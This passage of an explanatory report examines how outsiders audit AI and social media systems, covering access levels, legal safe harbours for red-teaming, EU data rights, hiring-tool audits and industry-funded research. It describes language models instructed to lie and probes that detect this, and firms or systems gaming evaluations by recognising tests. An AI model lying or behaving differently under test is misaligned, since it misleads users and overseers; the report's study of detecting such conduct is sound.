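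The result depends on how carefully the firm cheats. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers swapped in the most similar application with the opposite result, without matching the model's confidence. The substitutes were mostly borderline cases, and the numerical score alone was enough to detect them almost perfectly. Even without internal access, auditors can make cheating harder by sending some queries through ordinary accounts, since the firm can't substitute answers for an auditor it doesn't recognise.

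The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had answered simple factual questions after being told either to be truthful or to deceive. For example, Llama replied that Bishkek was a kind of Kyrgyz cuisine when told to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions. The table shows the average AUROC for the largest probes.

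| What the probe received | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and token probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| These and the layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| These and five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Access to one layer helped slightly more than having 30 times as many transcripts, and adding the other five layers helped very little. Making the probe 25 times larger never raised the average score by more than 0.035. The pattern varied between models, and for Mistral, a large number of transcripts could make up for the missing layers.

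These lies were also unusually easy to check. Anyone with an encyclopaedia could have caught the one about Bishkek, but the probe received the text only as a summary of word counts. A better method could therefore extract more information from the replies alone, and the researchers acknowledge that their scores are a lower limit on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie absent from their training data, such as denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose. Even with full access and all the transcripts, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models lied by choosing a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. Training on more transcripts often made the results slightly worse, perhaps because the probes learned features specific to lies told on instruction.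 An evaluator who trained a detector on such lies would so have little reason to trust it on a chatbot that flatters its users.

The first two tasks also differ greatly from audits of real products. Their classifiers used only five pieces of information about each case, and the researchers knew every true answer, which a real auditor would not. The numerical results are unlikely to hold for a commercial hiring tool, but the reason behind the fairness result should still apply. An auditor who wants to measure a pattern in a system's outputs would usually do better to request a higher query limit than access to its activations.

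### Which questions need which access?

Goyal and colleagues did not test usage records or experiments inside a product, though they suggest others could extend their method to usage records. For most public-interest questions, evaluators can work out the minimum access they need by identifying where the necessary information exists.

| Question | Minimum access |
|---|---|
| Does a chatbot give worse answers to speakers of some dialects? | An ordinary account and many queries |
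| Do its safeguards weaken when a user persists? | An ordinary account |
| What share of its users show signs of dependence? | Usage records |
| Does an employer's screening tool reject more qualified applicants from one group? | The tool's decisions and independent evidence of applicants' qualifications |
| Does a plea to stay make users lonelier? | An experiment inside the product, with surveys |
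| Did the firm know about a fault before release? | Internal documents and staff |

An ordinary account is enough to answer the first two questions because the evaluator can create the situation and observe the whole result. Answering the third requires usage records, which show how often a situation arises among real users. Records alone can't establish whether the plea makes users lonelier, so the firm would have to show it to some users at random and withhold it from others.

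The evaluator would not need the model's weights for such an experiment, or even need to know how the model works. The firm could run it as an ordinary A/B test, while the evaluator chose the outcome to measure, wrote the survey and published the result. Some questions require a larger experiment. For example, to learn how creators would respond to a new ranking, a platform would have to apply it to a whole country or language community.

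### Why firms limit access

Firms worry about trade secrets, users' privacy, security and the cost of supervising visitors. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, list what a firm may want to hide, including the model's weights, its design and the methods used to train it. Even token probabilities can reveal some of this, since researchers have used them to work out the size of a commercial model's internal layers.

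For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts and rated the security risks of each kind of access. They judged permission to alter a model the most dangerous, because an intruder could remove its safeguards or plant a hidden fault. They rated the risk of theft as high for reading a model's internals and medium for sending it queries. Someone who can only send queries can still copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done.

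These ratings are informed judgements rather than measured frequencies, and the project had Google's support. Most of the incidents that Hurel and colleagues cite involved customers, employees or criminals rather than evaluators. The clearest exception is Meta's release of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, after which the full model appeared on a public file-sharing network. That is a good reason not to send researchers a copy of the weights, but it gives little reason to stop them querying a model on the firm's own servers, since an evaluator with an ordinary account can do only what millions of customers already can.

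The privacy objection is strongest for usage records, which the ratings do not cover separately, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and they are the ones a leak would harm. An evaluator can often avoid reading these records. For example, the evaluator could define dependence and supply an automated judge. The firm could then run it on a random sample of conversations and return only the totals. Someone would still have to read a few conversations to check the judge, preferably with the users' permission.

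The firm could also add a small random number to each total, so that nobody could tell whether a particular person was in the sample. Hurel and colleagues recommend a formal version of this, called differential privacy, for protecting data. An error of ten hardly matters in a count of 20,000 but could make a count of 12 useless, so the method suits common harms better than rare emergencies.

Firms sometimes have less respectable reasons for secrecy. Bucknall and colleagues point out that hiding a training dataset can help a firm defend itself against claims that it infringed copyright or mishandled data. An outsider usually can't tell whether a firm is refusing access to protect its users or itself. Self-protection becomes more likely if the firm also rejects a method that would keep users' data private.

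Supervising evaluators also takes staff time and can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing practices from other industries, where firms appoint one person to deal with auditors and give the auditors accounts that expire automatically.

### Why evaluators need secrets too

If a firm sees the test questions, they may end up in its training data, and the model may then do well on them without improving at anything else. This can happen by accident, since firms train models on enormous collections of text. For this reason, the organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and did not send their fully private set through the company's API.

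A firm can sometimes game a metric just by knowing what it is. If an evaluator counts only the share of suicidal users whom a chatbot refers to a crisis line, for example, the firm can score 100% by adding the line's phone number to every reply. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software recognised official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and changed how the car ran. An AI firm would find this easier than Volkswagen did, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the system throughout.

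A firm's security measures make it harder for evaluators to keep their tests hidden from the firm. Hurel and colleagues recommend that firms log evaluators' sessions and review their queries for signs of theft, but a firm that does so will also see the test. Some firms offer not to store what customers send, but outsiders cannot verify that they keep this promise.

Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem. Let P be what each side wants to keep private and R what it needs from the other. The problem exists when both overlaps contain something:

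P(firm) ∩ R(evaluator) ≠ ∅ and P(evaluator) ∩ R(firm) ≠ ∅

An evaluator may need the model's activations, which the firm wants to hide. The firm also needs proof that the evaluator is not stealing the model, which may require seeing the evaluator's secret test questions.

When evaluators keep their questions secret, other researchers can't check them for mistakes. Firms can also give better help when they know what an evaluator is trying to do. Anthropic said after an early outside audit that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their methods. An evaluator can compromise by publishing the scoring rules and some sample questions, and releasing the rest only once they are no longer in use.

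### Technical remedies

The simplest remedy is a trusted intermediary that sees both the model and the test and tells the firm and the evaluator only what each needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the firm has to give up some control and both sides have to agree on whom to trust.

Cryptography could reduce the need for trust. With a zero-knowledge proof, a firm can show that it ran a particular calculation on a particular model without revealing the model. The proposals Bucknall and colleagues reviewed protected only the firm, because they assumed that the firm could see the whole audit.

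Secure enclaves can keep the firm's model private from the evaluator and the evaluator's questions private from the firm. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read it. The firm supplies its model and the evaluator supplies the questions, both in encrypted form. The chip can certify which software the enclave is running, so each side can check it before handing over its decryption keys. The enclave then runs the test and releases only the results that both sides have agreed to share.

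An early demonstration required revealing the model's design to the evaluator. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports a pilot in November 2026 that kept both the model and the questions secret. The organisers, who included Google staff, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from a safety benchmark called AILuminate, using a single type of NVIDIA chip in Google's cloud. They believe this was the first such test of a company's proprietary model on another organisation's closed benchmark.

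The pilot shows that the method can work for a small commercial model. Larger models run on many chips at once, which are harder to protect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (June 2025) estimated that secure evaluations of this kind were one to four years away, and warned that it was unclear how well existing chips would resist a deliberate attack. Their resistance matters when the firm being tested also owns the building that houses the chips.

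*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes new hardware that would prove a test ran on the right model and reveal nothing except the final result. That would protect secrets well, but a final score is a poor basis for research, because an evaluator who can't read the model's replies can't discover unexpected faults or notice an automated judge's mistakes. The developer and the evaluator would have to agree to release at least some of the replies.

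Proving which model was tested also does not prove that users get the same one. Unless outsiders can verify the version in the product, a firm could submit a careful version for testing and release a more flattering one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a modest first step, which is to give each version an identification number that reveals nothing else about it. The number would help honest firms and evaluators compare results, but a dishonest firm could attach it to the wrong model if there were no technical verification.

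Evaluators can't use an enclave to recruit users for a survey, or to make a firm run an experiment or agree to a test. Bucknall and colleagues note that outside evaluations depend mostly on voluntary agreements, so a firm that dislikes an evaluator's terms can decline without penalty. Better technology weakens the argument that access would expose secrets, but it doesn't help when a firm refuses access because it would rather not know the results.

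## What does the law forbid, allow and require?

Most outside tests of an AI system require at least an ordinary user account, and the firm that runs the system sets the account's terms. If the firm objects to an evaluator's questions, it can refuse to help, close the account, threaten to sue, or go to court. A few laws, however, require firms to share data or pay for an audit.

### Bans and lawsuits

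In 2020, New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political ads they saw on Facebook. That October, Facebook told the researchers to shut the extension down and delete the data, because its terms banned automated collection. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to its public ad archive.

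Facebook justified its ban by citing its duty to protect users' privacy under an order from the Federal Trade Commission. The agency replied within days that the order allowed good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook did not need to sue, because a firm can ban a researcher at little expense and without a judge's approval. A ban can also end the researcher's other work on the same platform.

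In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which had reported that hate speech was spreading on the platform. X accused the group of scraping posts in breach of the platform's terms and of misusing another organisation's login to an analysis tool. It sought tens of millions of dollars, mainly for lost advertising. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the case, which he described as "about punishing the Defendants for their speech", and X appealed.

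The ruling in X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) protects published criticism more than scraping, because the judge objected largely to X's attempt to recover losses caused by what CCDH had said. Later that year, X changed its terms to charge anyone who views more than a million posts in a day $15,000 per million posts. That would let X claim a fixed sum without having to claim lost advertising revenue.

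Researchers also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, which forbids access to a computer without authorisation. Christian Sandvig, whose proposals for auditing platforms appear earlier, and other academics challenged the law in 2016. Some wanted to test hiring websites with fake profiles and feared prosecution. In 2020 a federal judge concluded that breaking a consumer website's terms is not in itself a crime under the Act.

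The US Justice Department went further in 2022, announcing that it would not charge people for good-faith security research. But CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* quotes a lawyer for HackerOne, a company that connects firms with people who find flaws in their software, as saying that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Finding that a chatbot flatters lonely people, for example, may not count as security research.

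Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, and it is also unclear when getting round a chatbot's safeguards counts as doing so. Researchers asked for an exemption to study bias and other faults in generative AI. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused, on the advice of the US Copyright Office. The Office recognised the value of the research but thought the main obstacle was firms' control of their platforms rather than section 1201.

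The refusal to grant an exemption did not make the research illegal, and granting one would not have stopped a firm from closing a researcher's account. The government reconsiders these exemptions every three years, so researchers can ask again in the 2027 round.

### How exposed are chatbot evaluators?

Chatbot firms have more control over outsiders than social media firms do, because users need accounts and the answers are private. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing pictures. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and the company made it harder to open new accounts by blocking credit cards and email addresses.

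The risk depends on what an evaluator tests. Asking a chatbot the same question in two dialects is unlikely to break its rules. But firms' usage policies generally forbid attempts to get round safeguards or produce hateful or abusive material, so an evaluator who poses as a determined teenager may break them on purpose. Longpre et al. report that some researchers choose milder tests for this reason. Their evidence comes from informal discussions with one another and with colleagues, which leaves out anyone who was too worried to start testing.

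### Two kinds of safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise or rule that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits or account bans. Longpre and colleagues argue that researchers need both protections and propose a separate commitment for each.

Under a legal safe harbour, a firm would promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules, such as protecting users' privacy and giving the firm time to fix a dangerous flaw before publishing it. A researcher who broke the rules would lose this protection, but the firm would not have the final say on whether someone had acted in good faith. The promise would cover only civil claims by that firm, so a researcher could still be prosecuted, for example for generating illegal images.

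A technical safe harbour would keep researchers' accounts open. But a criminal can also claim to be a researcher. To guard against this, firms could let universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance and give them traceable access to the API. The institution would then answer for any misuse. Alternatively, a firm could suspend accounts as usual but offer a transparent appeal, preferably with an independent reviewer.

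A promise not to sue would not alone have stopped Facebook from closing the Ad Observatory's accounts. A technical safe harbour alone would have let CCDH keep collecting posts, but X could still have sued it.

In response to a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour for security research to "academic model safety research", though the scope remained ambiguous. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) drew on the same team's review of seven developers and concluded that none offered comprehensive protection, even though more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter asking for it.

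By early 2026 the leading firms still tightly controlled outside testing. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI chose the members of its network of outside testers and assigned their work. Anthropic's disclosure policy protected people who tested its systems solely to find a reportable vulnerability, and asked them to coordinate with the company before publishing. These terms are reasonable for a flaw criminals could exploit, but poorly suited to a study of whether a chatbot makes people lonelier, where delay mainly protects the firm's reputation.

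HackerOne launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026. A firm that adopts it authorises good-faith testing of its AI systems, including attempts to bypass safeguards or find unintended outputs, and agrees not to take legal action over that testing. HackerOne also wants firms to use common research practice to settle disagreements about what counts as good faith, rather than deciding alone.

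HackerOne's AI safe harbour is close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal, but firms have to opt in to it. HackerOne's older safe harbour for ordinary security research is on by default. Adopting the AI version also doesn't change which products a firm has opened to testing. The framework is therefore most useful to researchers studying firms that already welcome them.

Even a protected researcher may not know where to report a flaw. Farid Johnson, policy director of the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a paper by 34 experts who found that researchers often leave AI flaws unreported or report them to only one developer when several are affected. The experts want a central system for reporting flaws as well as safe harbours.

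### Data rights in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives some researchers a right to data, so they do not have to rely on a firm's goodwill. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. These firms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, which include harm to human rights, elections, children, and people's physical and mental well-being (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The European Commission can fine a firm up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

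The firms must also commission independent audits every year. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the published assessments and audits as "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". Scott and Jahangir built an AI tool to search them. Each firm assesses its own risks, so an outsider with a different question needs the firm's data.

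Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms. Researchers apply to the firm for data that anyone can see on its platform, such as public posts, and both academics and researchers from non-profit organisations can qualify. For non-public data, such as recommendation histories or internal documents, a public authority vets the applicants.

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) set out the conditions for this second route. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and request only what they need. Their project must study systemic risks in the EU or what firms do about them, and they must publish the results free of charge. Applicants do not have to be based in the EU.

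A researcher can apply for a platform's data through the regulator in their own country, but the regulator where the platform is established decides. For most large platforms that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. It normally has 80 working days either to send the platform a formal request for the data or to explain to the researcher why it won't.

The firm can't simply refuse, but it can then ask for changes on the grounds that it does not have the data, or that sharing them would endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. Commercial sensitivity is a reason to change how researchers see the data, perhaps on a secure computer that they can't copy from, but not automatically a reason to withhold them. The firm can also propose mediation, which does not bind the regulator.

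Article 40 covers only data that already exist. If a firm has never measured whether a new feature makes users lonelier, a researcher can't use the article to make it run an experiment to find out. Researchers have asked for records of the A/B tests that platforms already run, which they might use to answer some of the same questions.

### The first requests

The rules for non-public data came into force on 29 October 2025. Goanta and Iamnitchi, who work at Dutch universities, applied with a colleague as soon as the portal opened. They wanted TikTok data, including reported content and internal moderation guidelines, to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) reports that the Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026 on five of seven criteria.

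Some of the faults were easy to fix. For example, the applicants failed to prove that they were researchers because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. Other faults would take more work, because the applicants would have to justify each type of data and show that their security was good enough. Goanta and Iamnitchi had expected something like a grant application, but the process was a legal procedure that required help from their universities' lawyers, security staff and data protection officers. They accept much of the blame and think strict safeguards are right for such sensitive data. But one of them is a legal scholar, and two of the team had taken part in a pilot of the process, so less experienced applicants will probably struggle too.

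Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, reported in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). A researcher who wants to compare several platforms must apply separately for each, and most of those applications go to the same Irish office.

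The route for public data has produced more results, but they vary by firm. Snurblog reports that X rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three-quarters. The two firms may not have received equally good applications, but a gap that large suggests they interpret the same law very differently.

The Commission's enforcement has so far concerned public data. It accepted binding commitments from AliExpress in June 2025 and preliminarily found Meta and TikTok in breach in October 2025. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers. No firm has yet faced a penalty for withholding non-public data, which is unsurprising if regulators have barely begun to request it.

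### Are chatbots covered?

ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to come under the strictest DSA rules, according to *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026). The Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. CADE's *EU classifies ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox as very large online services* explains that the Commission considers ChatGPT a hybrid because it can both search the web and generate answers. The law firm Slaughter and May expects that OpenAI will have to comply by January 2027.

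A vetted researcher could now request ChatGPT's usage records, because the Act counts harm to mental well-being as a systemic risk. This could matter a great deal for research on well-being, since outsiders previously had no right to see chatbots' usage records. To protect users' privacy, regulators will probably insist that researchers see only totals or analyze the records on a secure computer.

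The designation does not cover other companies' chatbots. Article 40 would not apply to a companion app with five million European users, no matter how dependent on it they became.

### New York City's mandatory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

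The law prescribes the metric:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women, the women's impact ratio is 24% / 30%, or 0.8. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but they do not have to examine age or disability. The ratio does not account for candidates' qualifications, so a tool that chose people at random would score well.

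Many tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This measure can hide a large disparity among the top candidates. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 140 of them are men, women are less than half as likely as men to get an interview.

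The city's law sets no minimum ratio. US employment regulators have long treated anything below 0.8 as a warning sign, but an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and still comply with the law. The employer or the software vendor pays the auditor, who must not have helped to develop or use the tool and must have no financial interest in either company. These rules exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest but let the companies choose the auditor.

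In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports for 18 and notices to candidates for 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and the city's rules interpret this narrowly. Each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies, and someone who finds no audit on a website can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

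The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in a report published in December 2025. The responsible city agency had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law, because a rejected candidate may never learn that software was involved. The penalties also give employers a reason not to publish their results. The fine for a first violation is at most $500, whereas a published ratio of 0.4 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. Fines can accumulate daily, but only if the city discovers the violation.

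New York's experience is evidence against letting firms decide whether the law covers them, more than against mandatory audits in general. Under the DSA, the Commission publishes a list of the services covered, so a listed firm can't quietly exempt itself. A public register of hiring tools would have the same effect in New York.

### Which rules cover fairness and well-being?

The table summarises the main rules as of December 2026.

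| Rule | Main concern | Applies from | Who does the testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Many risks, including discrimination and harm to well-being | Already in force; ChatGPT by January 2027 | The firm, auditors it pays, and vetted researchers |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Safety and rights, including fairness | December 2027 for uses such as hiring | Mostly the developer |
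| EU AI Act, most capable general models | Mainly catastrophic risk | Already in force | The developer, with outside evaluators under a voluntary code |
| California's frontier AI law | Catastrophic risk only | January 2026 | The developer |
| New York State's RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk only | January 2027 | The developer |
| Companion chatbot laws in California and New York State | Well-being | Already in force | No outside testing required |
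| New York City's Local Law 144 | Fairness in hiring | July 2023 | An auditor paid by the employer or vendor |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Treatment of individuals | January 2027 | No testing required |

The EU's AI Act classifies software for hiring, lending and similar decisions as high-risk and requires developers to check their data for bias, but the EU has postponed these duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For the most capable general-purpose models, the accompanying code of practice concentrates on dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, though it also covers harmful manipulation.

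California's frontier AI law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Small harms spread across many people, such as a chatbot making ten million users slightly lonelier, do not qualify. Developers must disclose whether outsiders helped assess the risks, but they do not have to involve any.

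The companion chatbot laws address well-being more directly. California and New York State both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are not talking to a person. From July 2027, California will also require companies to report how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year. That figure is a weak proxy for safety, because it rises both when a chatbot gets better at recognising distress and when more of its users are distressed.

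Colorado's original AI Act came closest to a general duty to prevent unfair outcomes. It would have required reasonable care and annual impact assessments (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). The replacement drops both. It also removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). xAI's lawsuit could still delay the replacement (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

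The new law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), gives rights to individuals instead. A company that rejects someone with the help of an automated tool must explain the tool's role within 30 days. The person can correct mistakes in their data and ask a human to reconsider the decision where that is "commercially reasonable". The law does not apply to advertising, recommendations or content moderation, and it exempts general chatbots whose makers neither intend nor allow them to be used for such decisions.

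Individual explanations won't reveal a disparity between groups, but rejected applicants can also ask for the tool's name, version and developer. If enough of them shared the answers with a university team, the team could work out which employers use the same software and whether they reject the same people.

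## Who pays outside evaluators, and how independent are they?

New York City requires bias audits of hiring software but lets the employer or the vendor choose and pay the auditor. An auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, but that doesn't prove auditors act on it. To find out, researchers would have to change how auditors are chosen and paid and see whether their reports change. The best evidence of this kind comes from audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

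### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required some heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. The plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped measurements and made up results.

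Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. They left about half of 473 plants under the existing system and changed four things for the rest:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
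- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system. The table shows how many readings of particles in the plants' smoke were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

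| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' repeat readings | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded this limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%.

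Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors. Those plants also polluted less. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the four economists' research network, reports a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. In 2015 Gujarat began using software to assign auditors at random across the state.

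The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues expect the changes to work best together. For example, if an auditor earns a generous fee but nobody checks the readings, the plant can still pay for a favourable report.

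Gujarat's auditors knew what to measure, the law set a limit, and a second engineer could repeat the reading with the same equipment. But two honest evaluators of a chatbot can disagree about what counts as a harmful answer. Gujarat's regulator could also act on what it learned, and in the year before the experiment it had disconnected the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants. Many AI evaluators report to nobody with such powers.

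The new system made auditors more honest about metrics that the regulator had already chosen for them. An AI evaluator is less likely to invent results than to choose an easier question or describe a bad result gently, and repeating the test would not reveal either.

### Working with Meta on the 2020 election

Academics who study a firm with its cooperation face this subtler influence. In August 2020, Facebook (2020) announced a partnership to study how Facebook and Instagram affected the US election. Professors Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the outside team and chose 15 other academics. With the company, now called Meta, they ran experiments in which some users deactivated their accounts and others saw a chronological feed.

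To protect their independence, the academics accepted no money from Meta, although the company paid for the research. They registered their plans in advance, had the final say over methods and interpretation, and hired their own press team. Meta's executives were not supposed to see the first results until a few weeks before publication. The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who spent more than 500 hours in its meetings.

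Wagner judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not recommend the project as a model, because it had "independence by permission" from Meta. He described the limits of that permission in an interview, Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. The academics never held the raw data on individual users. Meta could block work that threatened users' privacy or the company's legal obligations. It also refused to let the academics invent new features and test whether these reduced polarisation, so they could study only alternatives that Meta was willing to consider.

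Outsiders are also limited by not knowing what data a firm holds, since they can't always ask the right question. One team asked Meta for data on who follows whom, and Meta said no. After the journal *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that network data would have been possible, and that another team was already using a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything.

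Meta's researchers also suggested finishing the experiments first, partly because they were quick to analyse. They told Wagner that the papers on the experiments were the least likely to find large effects. The academics agreed to this order, so the first four papers, published in July 2023, mostly reported that changing people's feeds had little effect on their attitudes. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented them as further evidence that the key features of Meta's platforms do not cause harmful polarisation on their own. *Science* objected to Meta's interpretation, and Wagner said the journal was right.

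Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". That fairly describes their control over the analysis, but it overlooks Meta's influence on the questions and the order of the papers. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* also describes the company as closely involved in choosing the questions and methods.

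### The feed that changed during the experiment

One of the first papers compared Facebook's usual algorithm with a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020. It reported that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (September 2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary changes to its algorithm around the election, which the earlier paper had not mentioned. The changes were partly meant to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud.

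Using another dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election. Suppose such sources made up 10% of the chronological feed and, given the 41% gap between the feeds, 5.9% of the algorithmic one. If the emergency changes lowered the algorithmic figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 7.8% without them, and the gap would have been 22% instead of 41%.

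The true correction is probably smaller, because the drop began on 3 November and overlapped with only 51 of the experiment's 91 days. The two studies also defined untrustworthy sources differently. The algorithm probably showed people less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but by less than the paper reported. The criticism matters more for the conclusion about polarisation, because the experiment partly tested an unusually cautious version of the algorithm and is therefore weaker evidence about the version people used in ordinary months.

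The original paper acknowledged that a different ranking system might give different results, but the editors of *Science* thought readers needed a more prominent warning. According to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, which quotes The Wall Street Journal, *Science* published an editorial saying the emergency measures may have swayed the paper's conclusions.

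The academics had registered their plans in advance, but this did not cover the problem, because Meta had no duty to register its own changes or tell the public when it made them. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a firm could temporarily improve its algorithm when it knows that researchers are watching. They don't show that Meta did so, and the election gave it a good reason to change the algorithm. These critics also depended on Meta for their data, in a dataset that Facebook has not updated since 2022.

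### What universities can afford

The academics could refuse Meta's money because their universities already employed them and they had other funds for research assistants and publicity. Wagner doubts that researchers in many other countries could do the same. Academics who study social media firms often become temporary employees of those firms to get the raw data. They then have reason to keep the firm happy because they depend on it for both pay and access. Even unpaid academics have reason to keep the firm happy if they hope to use its data again.

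The work also takes a long time. The academics planned 17 papers, and the first four appeared more than two and a half years after the election. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, called the research "already historical" when it came out, because Instagram had moved to a much more algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021. The delays also hurt careers. The lead author of a broader study of what people saw on Facebook was an assistant professor who needed the paper to get tenure, but it had to wait behind the quicker experiments.

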